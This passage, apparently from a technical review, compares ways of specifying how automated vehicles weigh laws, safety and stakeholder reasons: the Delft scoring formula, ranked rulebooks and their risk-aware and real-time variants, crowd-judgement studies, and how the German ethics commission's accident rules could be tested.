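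The study builds on the idea of meaningful human control, which comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it two conditions. Under the tracking condition, a system's behaviour has to respond to the relevant human reasons. Under the tracing condition, it must be possible to trace responsibility for the outcome to a suitably informed person. The interviews were meant to find the reasons that a vehicle should track, and they produced thirteen categories:

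- **Law and society:** regulatory compliance, social legitimacy, fairness and equality, adaptation to local norms, environmental responsibility.
- **People in and around the vehicle:** safety, efficiency, comfort, public acceptance, interaction with other road users.
- **Control of the vehicle:** continuous monitoring, the driver's readiness, handing over control.

Five of the thirteen reasons each come from a single expert: environmental responsibility, public acceptance and the three about control. The list therefore shows the range of possible reasons better than how widely people share them. The driver's readiness and the handover matter only in cars that still rely on a human driver.

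The experts then watched a video of a vehicle behind a cyclist riding at half its speed. The opposite lane is empty, but double yellow lines forbid crossing into it, and the passenger has an important meeting. Only one expert, the specialist in law, argued that the vehicle should stay behind the cyclist. Several thought it should overtake, because following might hold up traffic, stress the cyclist or frustrate the passenger. These answers can't be counted as votes, because the questions asked what the people in the video would do, and only some of the experts added what the vehicle ought to do.

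The experts also disagreed about the law in general. Several called it a moral baseline, while one would let vehicles exceed the speed limit to keep pace with traffic if that was safer. But at least two of those who called the law a baseline also gave reasons for crossing the line to overtake the cyclist. Experts cited safety both for and against crossing, since overtaking and holding up other drivers are both risky.

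Suryana and colleagues derive three guidelines from the interviews. Safety always comes first. If strict obedience to the law conflicts with comfort, efficiency or the environment, the vehicle should do what is practical, as long as it fully maintains safety. Obeying the law remains the default, but limited deviations can be justified when the law conflicts with more important values. Only the lawyer dissented, so a panel with more lawyers, or with some police officers, might have been less willing to set the law aside.

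### Scoring the alternatives

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, turn the tracking condition into a formula. A trajectory T receives the score

S(T) = B · Σᵢ wᵢ · Σⱼ αᵢⱼ · Fᵢⱼ(T).

Fᵢⱼ(T) measures from 0 to 1 how well the trajectory satisfies reason j of person i, averaged over the manoeuvre. The weight αᵢⱼ is how much that reason matters to the person, and wᵢ is how much the person counts. The balance factor B penalises unequal treatment. It is 1 if everyone has the same weight and 0 if anyone has no weight.

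The test case for the formula is a vehicle behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a rural road with a 30 km/h speed limit and no oncoming traffic. Overtaking is forbidden here too. There are three stakeholders, each with one reason weighted at one third: a policymaker who wants the vehicle to keep to its lane, a driver who wants to save time, and a cyclist who wants to feel safe and comfortable. The vehicle can overtake with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind.

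Overtaking with a small gap scores highest and staying behind scores lowest, but the winner depends on the weights. Overtaking with a large gap wins when the cyclist is given a heavy weight, and staying behind wins when the policymaker is. Near the boundaries between these outcomes, a slight change in the weights can change the winner. Suryana and colleagues stress that the framework is meant to reveal such tensions, not to endorse breaking the law.

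The result depends at least as much on how each reason is scored. When the vehicle is one metre over the line, the policymaker's score at that moment is still 0.82, and at two metres it is 0.67. The driver's score starts to fall once the vehicle has followed the cyclist for longer than a set time, and ten seconds later it is down to 0.14. The cyclist's score also falls if the vehicle follows closely for too long. All these scores fall at the same rate per unit, so one second of excessive following lowers a score as much as one metre over the line. This equivalence is not among the weights, and nothing in the interviews supports it. The paper acknowledges that the police might see compliance as all or nothing. If any crossing of the line scored zero, staying behind the cyclist would score much better.

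The balance factor does less than its description suggests. It depends only on the weights, so it multiplies the scores of all four trajectories by the same number and can't change their order. Suppose that overtaking satisfies the policymaker, driver and cyclist to degrees of 0.85, 0.9 and 0.7, and staying behind to degrees of 1, 0.3 and 0.5. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, staying behind wins by 0.88 to 0.84. The balance factor is then about 0.13, which reduces the scores to 0.113 and 0.108, and staying behind still wins. If someone's weight is zero, every trajectory scores zero and the formula gives no advice. But a weight of 0.01 is allowed, and it leaves that person with almost no influence. (For weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the printed formula for the factor gives 0.40 and not the reported 0.487, which results from leaving out a division.)

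### Who takes part, and how much they count

In both approaches, the designer chooses the stakeholders. Alcaraz mentions the customer and the city administration as possible additions to the taxi example. The customer's absence is striking because the example's data include a customer's request to stop, but neither avatar has a rule that uses it. In the Delft scenario, drivers stuck behind the vehicle have no weight, although several experts mentioned traffic flow as a reason to overtake. Liao and colleagues argue that everyone affected by a system's moral behaviour should have a say, but someone still has to decide who those people are.

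Both approaches also leave open where the priorities should come from. Alcaraz takes the ranking of stakeholders as given, and the Delft framework prescribes no weights. The interviews could have helped, because the experts were also asked in the questionnaire to rank the intentions of the passenger, the cyclist and the policymakers, but Suryana and colleagues left those answers for future work. Even with those answers, the weights would reflect what researchers and engineers think cyclists deserve, since nobody took part as a cyclist.

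Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, propose consulting stakeholders while the vehicle is still in development. Developers start with rough assumptions about what stakeholders value, model typical encounters and use a program to search for situations where these values conflict. They show these situations to stakeholders, revise the assumptions and repeat. In the paper's example, developers model a vehicle that passes cyclists legally but too close for comfort. Cyclists might then point out that splashing water and noise matter as well as distance. The method has not been tried yet. It would improve the list of reasons, but developers would still have to decide whose discomfort takes priority.

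The choice between arguments and scores also affects the outcome. In an argument-based version of the cyclist case, the ban on crossing the line would hold unless an exception defeated it, however late the passenger was. Under the Delft formula with equal weights, each extra second behind the cyclist weakens the case for obeying the ban. Arguments therefore suit rules that delay alone should never override, such as a ban on driving through a crowd. Scores are better for matters of degree, such as how wide a gap to leave.

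### Explaining the verdict to the loser

Liao and colleagues wanted Jiminy to explain why it chose one action over another. The program identifies the winning argument, shows what defeated each objection and compares the result with the other sets of arguments it could have accepted. The taxi company would learn that its exception failed because a car park within 40 m had at least ten free spaces. This explanation is useful because the company can dispute it, perhaps by showing that the car park was closed. If the ranking decided the case, the explanation is much less useful, because the company learns only that law enforcement ranks higher.

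In Alcaraz's system, the explanation is also unavailable on the road. The avatars judge the taxi only during training, and the manufacturer can then remove them to protect the stakeholders' private information. After an accident, investigators could reconnect them to learn which norms were in force. Alcaraz suggests requiring legal authority for this, as for a house search, and expects it to give only hints about why the taxi acted as it did. The avatars can show that the taxi should not have stopped, but the taxi decided to stop based on the learned numbers.

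The Delft framework can show the policymaker how much was lost by crossing the line and how much the driver and cyclist gained. It can also work backwards from a manoeuvre to the weights under which it would have scored highest. A regulator could use this to check a vehicle's priorities without seeing its source code. But a cyclist who complains about the small gap would learn only that other people's reasons outweighed theirs. The only premises the cyclist could dispute are the weights and the way the framework measures comfort, and the Delft paper doesn't defend equal weights as the right ones.

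Suryana's doctoral thesis (2026), *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, brings the Delft work together and adds studies with users and a driving simulator. Suryana found that data on a vehicle's behaviour can partly show whether it tracks human reasons, but not who is responsible. A recording of the overtaking manoeuvre might therefore show that the vehicle gave the driver's time a lot of weight, but the cyclist would need other records to find out who decided that it should.

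## Ranked rules for choosing the lesser violation

Sometimes every manoeuvre available to a vehicle breaks a rule. If the planner adds up scores, as in the Delft cyclist case, avoiding a long enough delay can outweigh obeying a traffic rule. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, rank the rules instead, so that a lower rule matters only when the higher ones leave the choice open. They developed these rankings, called rulebooks, at the driverless-car company nuTonomy.

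### Violations and ranks

In a rulebook, a rule is a function r that assigns each trajectory x a non-negative number r(x). The trajectory includes the movements of everyone nearby, since a collision depends on them too. Zero means full compliance, and larger numbers mean worse violations. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, the function could return 1 for any speeding and 0 otherwise, but then a car that had to speed briefly would score no better for slowing down again. Censi and colleagues prefer to count the seconds above the limit, or to multiply them by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone still brakes. The degree of satisfaction in signal temporal logic serves a similar purpose, but in a rulebook engineers can choose a separate measure for each rule.

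A preorder ranks the rules. Every rule ranks at least as high as itself, and if a ranks at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c, then a ranks at least as high as c. Two rules can have equal rank, or there can be no ranking between them at all. Trajectory x is at least as good as y if, wherever x violates a rule more than y does, x violates some higher rule less:

for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), there is a rule r′ > r with r′(x) < r′(y).

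If the rules form a single list, the planner compares two trajectories on the top rule and moves down the list only if they tie, as in alphabetical order. Censi and colleagues prove that the comparison of trajectories is itself a preorder, so x can't be better than y, y better than z and z better than x.

Under the superiority relation in the Queensland encoding, a stronger rule can lift a ban altogether. But in a rulebook, a car that breaks a lower rule to obey a higher one has still broken the lower rule, and the score for that violation does not change.

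### A blocked lane

Suppose a broken-down van blocks the vehicle's lane beside a solid centre line, and the oncoming lane is empty. The vehicle can wait or pass:

| | Too little clearance | Distance over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 m | 30 s |
| Pass | 0 | 2 m | 2 s |

Both options tie on clearance, so the choice depends on how the line and progress rank:

- If the line outranks progress, waiting is better. After 30 seconds the van is still there and the numbers are the same, so the car waits for ever.
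- If progress outranks the line, the car passes.
- If neither outranks the other, each option is worse on one rule and no higher rule makes up for it. The rulebook gives no answer.

Censi and colleagues consider such gaps useful because a regulator can leave open whatever it has no view on and developers can fill in the rest. In their example, a vehicle can stop at an obstacle, squeeze past it within the lane, or cross the lane boundary. They rank getting past the obstacle above both clearance and lane keeping, but do not rank those two against each other. Either way of passing is therefore better than stopping, but neither is preferred to the other. When they ran nuTonomy's planner with lane keeping ranked above clearance, the vehicle stayed in its lane and passed a stationary vehicle too closely. When they ranked clearance above lane keeping, it crossed the lane boundary.

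Developers can complete a rulebook by ranking two unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank into one, or adding a new rule below all the others. Censi and colleagues prove that none of these steps reverses a strict preference between two trajectories. A manufacturer could therefore fill in a regulator's rulebook without reversing any of the regulator's strict preferences. The guarantee does not cover adding a rule higher up, where a forgotten safety rule would usually belong, so developers who add one need to check the earlier preferences again.

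In 2019, nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules. The researchers estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore, including minor ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in a dozen ranked groups. They wanted regulators to set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after public debate.

### One centimetre against half an hour

Strict ranking has a weakness. If not crossing the line outranks making progress, then crossing it by one centimetre counts as worse than a delay of any length.

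The same thing can happen with much higher stakes. In another nuTonomy test, two vehicles suddenly appeared in the planner's model of the road, 12 m ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 m/s and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needed almost 13 m to stop. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved and hit the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path left more room to brake. When collisions that were the car's own fault ranked as worse, it stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle there at a higher speed. Under that ranking, the car would make the same choice however much harder the impact was.

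A weighted sum avoids this by giving each violation a numerical penalty. If one metre over the line counts as much as 10 seconds of delay, the penalty is 22 for passing the van and 30 for waiting, so the car passes. At 20 seconds per metre, the penalty for passing rises to 42 and the car waits. The choice changes at 14 seconds per metre, and the penalty for crossing by one centimetre is always small.

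But if gains elsewhere can offset any violation, a planner can also accept a collision to save enough time. Someone also has to set conversion rates between units, as with the Delft scores. Strict ranking needs no such rates because it never compares violations of different rules by size. Engineers could measure the distance over the line in feet, or square it, without changing any choice.

Weights can reproduce a ranking when the score counts only whether a trajectory breaks each rule. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026), a set of driving tests with ranked rules, scores trajectories this way and gives each rule a weight of 2 to the power of the number of rules below it. Four rules in a single list then weigh 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule (8) is worse than breaking all the others together (7). If the score also measures how badly a rule is broken, no fixed weight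 is large enough. To stop the car from crossing the line by 1 cm to save 28 seconds, the weight would have to exceed 2,800 seconds per metre, and for 1 mm it would have to exceed 28,000.

### Tolerances, equal ranks and changing priorities

The simplest fix is to add a tolerance, replacing a violation r(x) with the amount by which it exceeds a limit γ, or with zero if it stays within the limit. If the line rule outranks progress but has a tolerance of 2 m, both options score zero on the line rule and the car passes the van. But the car may also cross the line by up to 2 m whenever that saves a second.

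It seems better to put a tolerance of 20 seconds on the delay and rank progress above the line rule. For the broken-down van, waiting exceeds the tolerance by 10 seconds and passing doesn't exceed it, so the car passes. If the van is only unloading and will leave in 15 seconds, neither option exceeds the tolerance, so the car follows the line rule and waits. A regulator can debate a limit of 20 seconds more easily than an exchange rate of 14 seconds per metre, since most people have a view on how long a driver should wait.

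The tolerance has to apply to the violation itself. If the planner instead ignores small differences in violation between trajectories, its preferences can form a cycle. Suppose three trajectories put the car 0, 0.4 and 0.8 m over the line, with delays of 30, 20 and 10 seconds, and the planner ignores differences of up to 0.5 m. It prefers 0.4 m to 0 m, and 0.8 m to 0.4 m, because it ignores the 0.4 m difference and picks the faster trajectory. But it prefers 0 m to 0.8 m, because that difference is too large to ignore.

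Another repair gives the line rule and the progress rule the same rank. One trajectory is then better than another only if it is at least as good on both rules, so equal rank alone doesn't resolve a conflict between them. Developers still have to combine the two rules, for example into a weighted sum. The weights then decide conflicts within the rank, while higher-ranked rules, such as collision avoidance, still take priority.

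The ranking can also depend on the situation. Chang and colleagues suggest that progress might outrank rules about the road layout for an ambulance on duty, and that a car with weak brakes should give more priority to keeping its distance. For the blocked lane, engineers could follow the German courts and let progress outrank the rule against crossing the line if the obstacle is a broken-down vehicle, but not if it is a queue of traffic. The planner must then distinguish the two, and a mistake would make it apply the wrong ranking.

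### The Reasonable Crowd

*The Reasonable Crowd* (2021) compared rulebooks with human judgement. Helou, Dusi and colleagues, most of them at the driverless-car company Motional, simulated 92 traffic scenes and 576 ways of driving through them. They showed pairs of videos of the same scene to 65 people on Amazon's crowdworking site, all with more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America, and asked which car drove more reasonably. The participants gave 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs. A statistical model used the answers to score each video, and the higher-scoring video in each pair counted as the crowd's choice.

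Experts wrote a rulebook of 14 rules without seeing these data. At the top are collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable people, then collisions with vehicles, then leaving the road. The rulebook could not rank 118 of the pairs, mostly because it set no priority between leaving too little room on the left and on the right. A small decision tree, trained on the crowd's answers, decided those pairs. The researchers also trained other models on the 14 violation scores:

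| Method | Agreement with the crowd |
|---|---|
| Rulebook, with the decision tree for unranked pairs | 78.4% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum) | 79.1% |
| Decision tree alone | 76.4% |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 82.3% |
| Median participant | 84.1% |

The weighted sum and the rulebook did about equally well, although only the weights came from the crowd's answers. This is decent evidence that, on average, ranking rules works nearly as well as weighting them. But the average doesn't show how each method handles the most important cases. In one pair, the car hit either a pedestrian or another vehicle, and 29 of 34 people considered hitting the vehicle more reasonable. The rulebook gave the same result, while the weighted sum and the random forest rated hitting the pedestrian as more reasonable.

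Another pair shows the weakness of strict ranking. One car drove much too close to a vehicle on its right. The other strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road, which breaks a higher-ranked rule. All 14 people who judged this pair preferred the car that strayed, but under the rulebook, the other car ranked higher. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a higher-ranked rule when they fall below a threshold learned from data.

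Other disagreements came from the rules themselves rather than their ranking. In one pair of videos, a car that changed lanes to keep away from a pedestrian on the pavement was rated better under the rulebook, but all 14 people favoured the car that stayed in its lane. The required distance was probably too large. In another pair, the car that passed people on the road at much higher speed was rated better because the rulebook's measure gave speed too little weight, but 33 of 34 people chose the slower car. The rulebook also had no rule about giving way at pedestrian crossings.

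Disagreement among people explains only part of the gap between the rulebook and the crowd. The rulebook with the decision tree agreed with the crowd on 57% of the pairs that split people almost evenly, where no method could do well. But it missed about 13% of the pairs on which more than nine in ten people agreed, and those misses make up roughly a quarter of its errors.

The videos also did not always show clearly whether the car had hit something, and viewers could hardly judge speed or comfort from them. The scenes contained no traffic lights, stop signs or bicycles, and the other road users never reacted to the car.

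### Fitting the ranking to people

Chang and colleagues tested a new rulebook on the same data in February 2026. It has 19 rules in seven groups, so that a user can rank groups instead of single rules. Their default ranking, from the top, is:

1. safety-critical rules, such as avoiding collisions
2. road compliance, such as keeping to the correct side
3. safety-enhancing rules, such as clearance from other vehicles
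4. rules that make the car predictable to others
5. precautionary measures
6. progress and passenger comfort, which are separate groups

This ranking agreed with the crowd on 80.9% of pairs. Adjusting thresholds, such as the required clearance, raised agreement to 81.8% on scenes not used for the adjustment.

They then adjusted the ranking separately for each scene. Starting from the default ranking, a program swapped two groups whenever this increased agreement with the crowd, and stopped when no swap helped. Safety-critical rules always stayed on top. Agreement rose to 86.0%, or 85.1% if the program could swap only neighbouring groups.

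Chang and colleagues conclude that people's priorities depend on the situation. The figure alone is weak evidence for this. Each scene has only about 18 pairs, and the program could choose among 24 orders of the remaining four groups, so some improvement would occur by chance. They don't describe testing the adjusted rankings on other pairs. A vehicle in a new situation would also have no crowd responses to draw on.

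In a more convincing example of theirs, several pedestrians walk up close to the car. Under the default ranking, the car should change lanes to restore the distance, but most people preferred it to hold its course, apparently because the pedestrians had caused the problem. The program moved predictability above clearance for this scene, but a rule that counts only reductions in clearance caused by the car would explain the judgement better. Chang and colleagues suggest distinguishing violations by who caused them.

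The way a rule measures a violation also affected the results. By default, a car breaks the rule about staying on the correct side of the road if any part of it is on the wrong side. When the researchers checked only the car's midpoint, as in one reading of the robot arm's forbidden cell, 69 preferences changed and agreement fell by two percentage points, nearly as much as the difference in agreement between this rulebook and the one from 2021.

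Neither study tested the conflict in the blocked lane. The 2021 rulebook has no rule about progress, and Chang and colleagues left progress and comfort out of the comparison because of limits in the data. They argue that including these two rules would not have reduced agreement, since both are at the bottom of the ranking. But that argument assumes progress belongs at the bottom, which is the point in question when a van blocks the road. Their paper also describes a Tesla that entered the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle, a choice that would be wrong under the default ranking.

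Ranked rules are also useful for comparing driving software. Chang and colleagues ran two simulated planners, one rule-based and one learned, through 27 near-accident scenes, most of them without pedestrians or cyclists. In the scenes without them, the rule-based planner broke at least one rule in 99% of runs and the learned one in 97%. These rates are nearly the same, but the weighted scores differ. With the weights of 1, 2, 4 and so on, scaled so that breaking every rule scores 1, the rule-based planner averaged 0.47 and the learned one 0.25, so the rule-based planner's violations were considerably more serious under this ranking.

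### When the outcome is uncertain

The comparisons so far assume that each action's outcome is certain. In traffic, almost any movement carries a small risk of collision. Suppose passing the van carries a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a car that the sensors missed, and waiting carries none. If the collision rule ranks highest and allows no risk, the vehicle has to wait, however the line and progress rules are ranked.

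Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, therefore gives each rule a tolerance for risk. For a trajectory τ, the violation of a rule is now a random quantity, because it depends on what other people do. A risk measure ρ turns it into one number, such as the average, the worst case, or the level that it stays below with a probability of 99.9%. The rule then counts only the excess over the tolerance γ:

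violation of τ = max(ρ − γ, 0).

In the paper's example, a car drives at 15 m/s towards people on the pavement 25 m ahead. Someone might stumble into the road, and some people might take a slowing car as an invitation to cross. The probabilities are invented for illustration:

| Manoeuvre | Chance of a collision | Impact speed squared | Other violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.1% | 225 | none |
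| Slow down gently | 1% | 175 | slight delay to traffic |
| Brake to a standstill | 0 | – | long delay, discomfort |
| Move over by 1 m | 0 | – | 1 m out of position in the lane |

Avoiding collisions ranks highest, followed by lane keeping. Traffic flow and comfort are below both, with no ranking between them. Each manoeuvre can come out best, depending on the risk measure and the tolerances:

- If a collision risk of 0.1% is acceptable, the car keeps its speed.
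- If it isn't, and the lane rule tolerates 1 m, the car moves over.
- If the lane rule tolerates less than 1 m, the car brakes to a standstill.
- If the collision rule looks only at the worst case and tolerates a squared impact speed of between 175 and 225, while the lane rule tolerates less than 1 m, the car slows down gently.

The last result is odd because slowing down makes a collision ten times as likely as keeping speed, but the worst-case measure depends only on how hard the impact would be. The braking result is also hard to defend, since the car stops completely for people on a pavement rather than moving over by a metre. Tolerances prevent such behaviour only if someone sets them well.

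Wongpiromsarn proves that these comparisons never form a cycle. If another trajectory has less excess risk than the best one on some rule, the best one has less excess risk on a rule that is not ranked lower. An engineer can cite that rule as the reason for the choice. A pedestrian given this explanation would learn which rule determined the choice, but not why a 0.1% risk was acceptable.

Comparing four manoeuvres is easy, but a planner may have to search through infinitely many. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, September 2026) presents a method for this search. Developers first complete the ranking into a single list. The program then divides the range of possible policies into boxes and calculates the risk at the centre of each. Given a limit on how quickly risk can change between policies, it can bound the risk throughout each box. Starting with the top rule,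 it discards boxes that can't contain a best policy, splits the others and carries the remaining ones down to the next rule. If the risk of some policies is within the tolerance, it keeps all of those policies and uses lower rules to choose among them.

The program can stop at any time and return its best policy so far, along with a proven bound on how far that policy is from the best possible result on each rule. Wongpiromsarn tested it on an artificial problem with a known solution and on simulated merging onto a highway, with rules on collisions, braking by the driver behind, headway and comfort. On the artificial problem, a standard search that always refined the most promising box left a large gap, because it neglected the rest. The guarantee depends on knowing how quickly the risk can change. Engineers can calculate this limit for the artificial problem, but in real traffic a slightly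 later merge may be much riskier, and they would have to justify the figure they use.

### Ten plans a second

A vehicle also has to decide quickly, and strict ranking is slow because the planner must solve one optimisation problem for each rank and fix the result before moving to the next. In *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026) solve a single problem instead. Their controller, developed at the truck company Torc Robotics, sorts nine families of rules into four tiers: safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency. It squares the violation in each tier and multiplies it by a weight that is much larger for higher tiers. The controller plans three seconds ahead and updates its plan ten times a second.

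In 150 simulated scenes based on Waymo's recordings of real traffic, the controller took a median of 28 milliseconds to compute a plan and at most 104, slightly more than the 100 available. Its average compliance rate across 16 safety and traffic rules differed from that of the recorded human drivers by only 0.04 percentage points. However, its compliance was 2.9 points lower for staying off surfaces unfit for driving and 2.3 points lower for speed limits, mostly in difficult scenes where its path differed a lot from the human's. The controller also used the recorded human path as a weak guide, which a vehicle on the road would have to replace.

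Hajieghrary and colleagues state that the weights favour the higher tiers without enforcing the ranking. Squaring the violations makes the penalty for small ones close to zero. If safety weighs 1,000 times as much as comfort, for example, a safety violation of 0.01 adds a penalty of 0.1, while a comfort violation of 1 adds a penalty of 1, so the controller accepts the safety violation. Most people would welcome that if the car only went a centimetre over a painted line. But the safety tier also contains the rules on collisions and the road edge, and the controller may relax those too. It treats only physical limits, such as maximum steering and braking, as absolute.

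The rules in a tier also share one allowance, as large as the worst violation among them, which keeps the problem small enough to solve in time. But once the car is too close to another vehicle, it can go some way over the road edge without any further penalty. The controller records how far it relaxed each rule in every cycle, so an engineer can find such cases afterwards. The record doesn't show whether a strict ranking would have led to a different plan. For future work, Hajieghrary and colleagues suggest an unsquared penalty, which would let them check this for each decision.

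## Ethical rules: the German ethics code and rules with exceptions

In 2016, Germany's transport ministry, the BMVI, appointed an ethics commission for automated driving, chaired by the former constitutional judge Udo Di Fabio. Its 14 members came from law, philosophy, engineering, the car industry, the Catholic Church and consumer groups. The commission set out 20 rules in BMVI's *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017). Two months later, the government adopted a plan to implement them, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*.

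Rules 7 to 9 concern accidents that the vehicle can no longer avoid:

- Protecting human life comes first. The vehicle has to accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to people.
- Genuine dilemmas, such as one life against another, depend on the situation. Nobody can standardise them or program them in a way that is beyond ethical question.
- The vehicle must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, gender or physical or mental condition.
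- It must not offset victims against one another, though general programming to reduce the number of injuries "may be justifiable".
- Those involved in creating the risk must not sacrifice people who are not involved.

A monitor that reads a single trace can't check any of these rules, because each compares what the vehicle did with something outside the trace.

### Life before property

The first rule is a ranking, so engineers can write it as a rulebook with injury to people above damage to property. The commission's explanation also ranks death above injury, and harm to highly developed animals above ordinary damage to property.

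A vehicle that swerves and knocks down a cyclist breaks the rule only if another manoeuvre, such as driving into a fence, would have spared the cyclist. An examiner therefore needs to know what else the vehicle could have done, either from the planner's log or from a simulator that replays the scene.

The commission itself objected that, under its rule, sparing one person by damaging property might injure many more. Hitting a road tanker could cause an oil spill, for example, and other damage could cut off a city's electricity. The commission kept the rule because a plausible rule that engineers can build, and that reduces harm in most cases, seemed better than one that nobody can build yet. In rulebook terms, the top rule counts only the injuries that the vehicle can predict.

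### One scene, two people

Suppose a vehicle can't stop in time, hits a 70-year-old and misses a child of eight. It may have hit the older person because of their age, or because that path gave it more room to slow down. The trace is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing what the vehicle would have done if the ages had been different.

Computer scientists call a requirement of this kind a hyperproperty, because it concerns sets of runs and not single runs. Here the sets are pairs. Let x ≈ y mean that runs x and y start from the same situation except for someone's personal features, and let m(x) be the manoeuvre that the vehicle chooses in run x. The requirement is

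for all runs x and y: x ≈ y → m(x) = m(y).

A tester can look for violations in a simulator:

1. Simulate a scene in which the vehicle is bound to hit somebody, and record the manoeuvre.
2. Change one person's age and nothing else.
3. Run the scene again and compare the manoeuvres.
4. Repeat this for many scenes and for the other features.

It is hard to change a pedestrian's age and nothing else. A child is shorter than an adult, moves differently and is more easily hidden by a parked car. If the tester changes only the label "child" that the perception software passes to the planner, the test will not catch a planner that uses height as a substitute for age. If the tester changes the whole simulated body, the vehicle may react later because it detected the child later. It seems sensible to run both versions. If the software makes random choices, the tester must also run each scene many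 times and compare how often each manoeuvre occurs.

Tests can reveal a breach but can't rule one out. To prove that there is none, engineers can treat two copies of the planner as one system and give both the same scene, changing only the ages of the people in it. The requirement that both copies choose the same manoeuvre is then an ordinary property of the combined system, which they can check with a model checker.

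Somebody also has to decide which features to change. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, ask whether obeying the law is a personal characteristic. (Lütge sat on the commission.) This rule protects a pedestrian from being singled out for crossing illegally only if it is. A person's role can matter too, because the commission protects people not involved in creating the risk. A tester who swaps a passenger with a bystander should therefore not always expect the same manoeuvre.

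### When age has to count

Section 3 of the German traffic code requires drivers to take particular care near children, elderly people and people who need help, above all by slowing down and being ready to brake. A vehicle that treated an eight-year-old at the kerb exactly like an adult would break this rule. The ban on distinctions therefore needs a condition. With U(x) for "harm to somebody has become unavoidable in run x", it becomes

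for all runs x and y: (U(x) ∧ U(y) ∧ x ≈ y) → m(x) = m(y).

At 50 km/h, a vehicle that brakes at 8 m/s² needs about 12 m to stop, not counting reaction time. If a child and an adult are on the road 15 m ahead, the vehicle can still stop, and it has a duty to take extra care around the child. If they are 10 m ahead and the vehicle has to hit one of them, it must not choose between them by age.

The tester has to start both runs at the moment when harm becomes unavoidable. Otherwise, a vehicle that correctly slowed down for the child reaches that moment at a lower speed than in the run with the adult, and the test detects a difference that the traffic code requires. A vehicle may also steer differently because it predicts that a child will run on and an adult will stop. The commission probably didn't mean this kind of distinction, but the test would still detect it.

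### Three lives against one

"No offsetting" and "reduce injuries" can require different manoeuvres. Suppose A, B and C are standing in the vehicle's lane, D is on the pavement, and the vehicle can't stop in time:

| Manoeuvre | Who dies |
|---|---|
| Brake in the lane | A, B and C |
| Swerve onto the pavement | D |
| Brake and steer to the edge of the lane | C |

If only the number of deaths counts, the last two manoeuvres are equally good. But swerving onto the pavement sacrifices D, who was safe, for the other three. One way to make the ban on offsetting checkable is to take braking in the lane as a baseline and require that nobody is worse off than under it. Swerving fails this test because D would be worse off. Steering to the edge passes because C would also have died under braking. For cases in which several lives are already under threat, the commission found it reasonable to demand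 the manoeuvre that kills the fewest people, but its members could not fully agree and recommended further study.

The commission accepts general programming to reduce injuries only if it reduces the risk to every road user equally, before anyone knows who will be hurt. It compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but is in everyone's interest before anyone knows who those few will be.

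Suppose the choice between braking in the lane and swerving onto the pavement arises ten times a year in a country of 30 million people. Always braking would kill 30 people a year, and always swerving would kill 10. If everyone is equally likely to be A, B, C or D, a program that swerves lowers each person's yearly risk of being killed this way from one in a million to one in three million. The condition is then met, even though each swerve offsets D against three others.

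Now suppose that 20 million of these people are only ever on the road and the other 10 million only on the pavement:

| Yearly risk of death | Program that brakes | Program that swerves |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million people on the road | 1.5 in a million | 0 |
| 10 million people on the pavement | 0 | 1 in a million |

The total still falls from 30 to 10, but the condition fails because people on the pavement are worse off. A regulator could check the condition by simulating a whole traffic system and comparing the risk to each group.

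Even where the condition holds, the commission refused to conclude that a vehicle may sacrifice one person to save several. Measures such as lower speeds and better brakes are therefore the safest way to satisfy both principles, because they reduce injuries without shifting them onto anyone else.

### Dilemmas without a rule

The commission left genuine dilemmas open for a legal reason. A driver who kills one person to save others acts unlawfully, but a court may later find that the driver was not culpable. Courts make such judgements after the event and according to its circumstances, so the commission thought programmers could not readily turn them into general instructions. It wanted an independent public agency to collect the lessons from accidents.

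But software without a rule for dilemmas still does something. If it always brakes in its lane, that is in effect its rule, and A, B and C die. Engineers can more easily specify how the vehicle keeps out of such situations. Rule 5 of the code calls for defensive, anticipatory driving, and part of this fits into an ordinary formula:

□(stopping distance < length of free road that the vehicle can see).

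A monitor can check this formula on a single trace.

### What German law adopted

Germany added vehicles without a driver to its Road Traffic Act in 2021. The version in force since the latest amendment, of May 2026, is Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909). Section 1e requires a system for avoiding accidents, and its wording covers only some of the commission's rules:

| Ethics commission | Section 1e |
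|---|---|
| Avoid accidents and reduce harm | required |
| Accept damage to property to prevent injury | the system weighs legal interests, with human life as the highest priority |
| No distinction by personal features | no "further weighting" by personal characteristics when human lives are at stake |
| No offsetting of victims | no rule |
| No sacrifice of uninvolved people | no rule |
| No standard solution for dilemmas | no rule |

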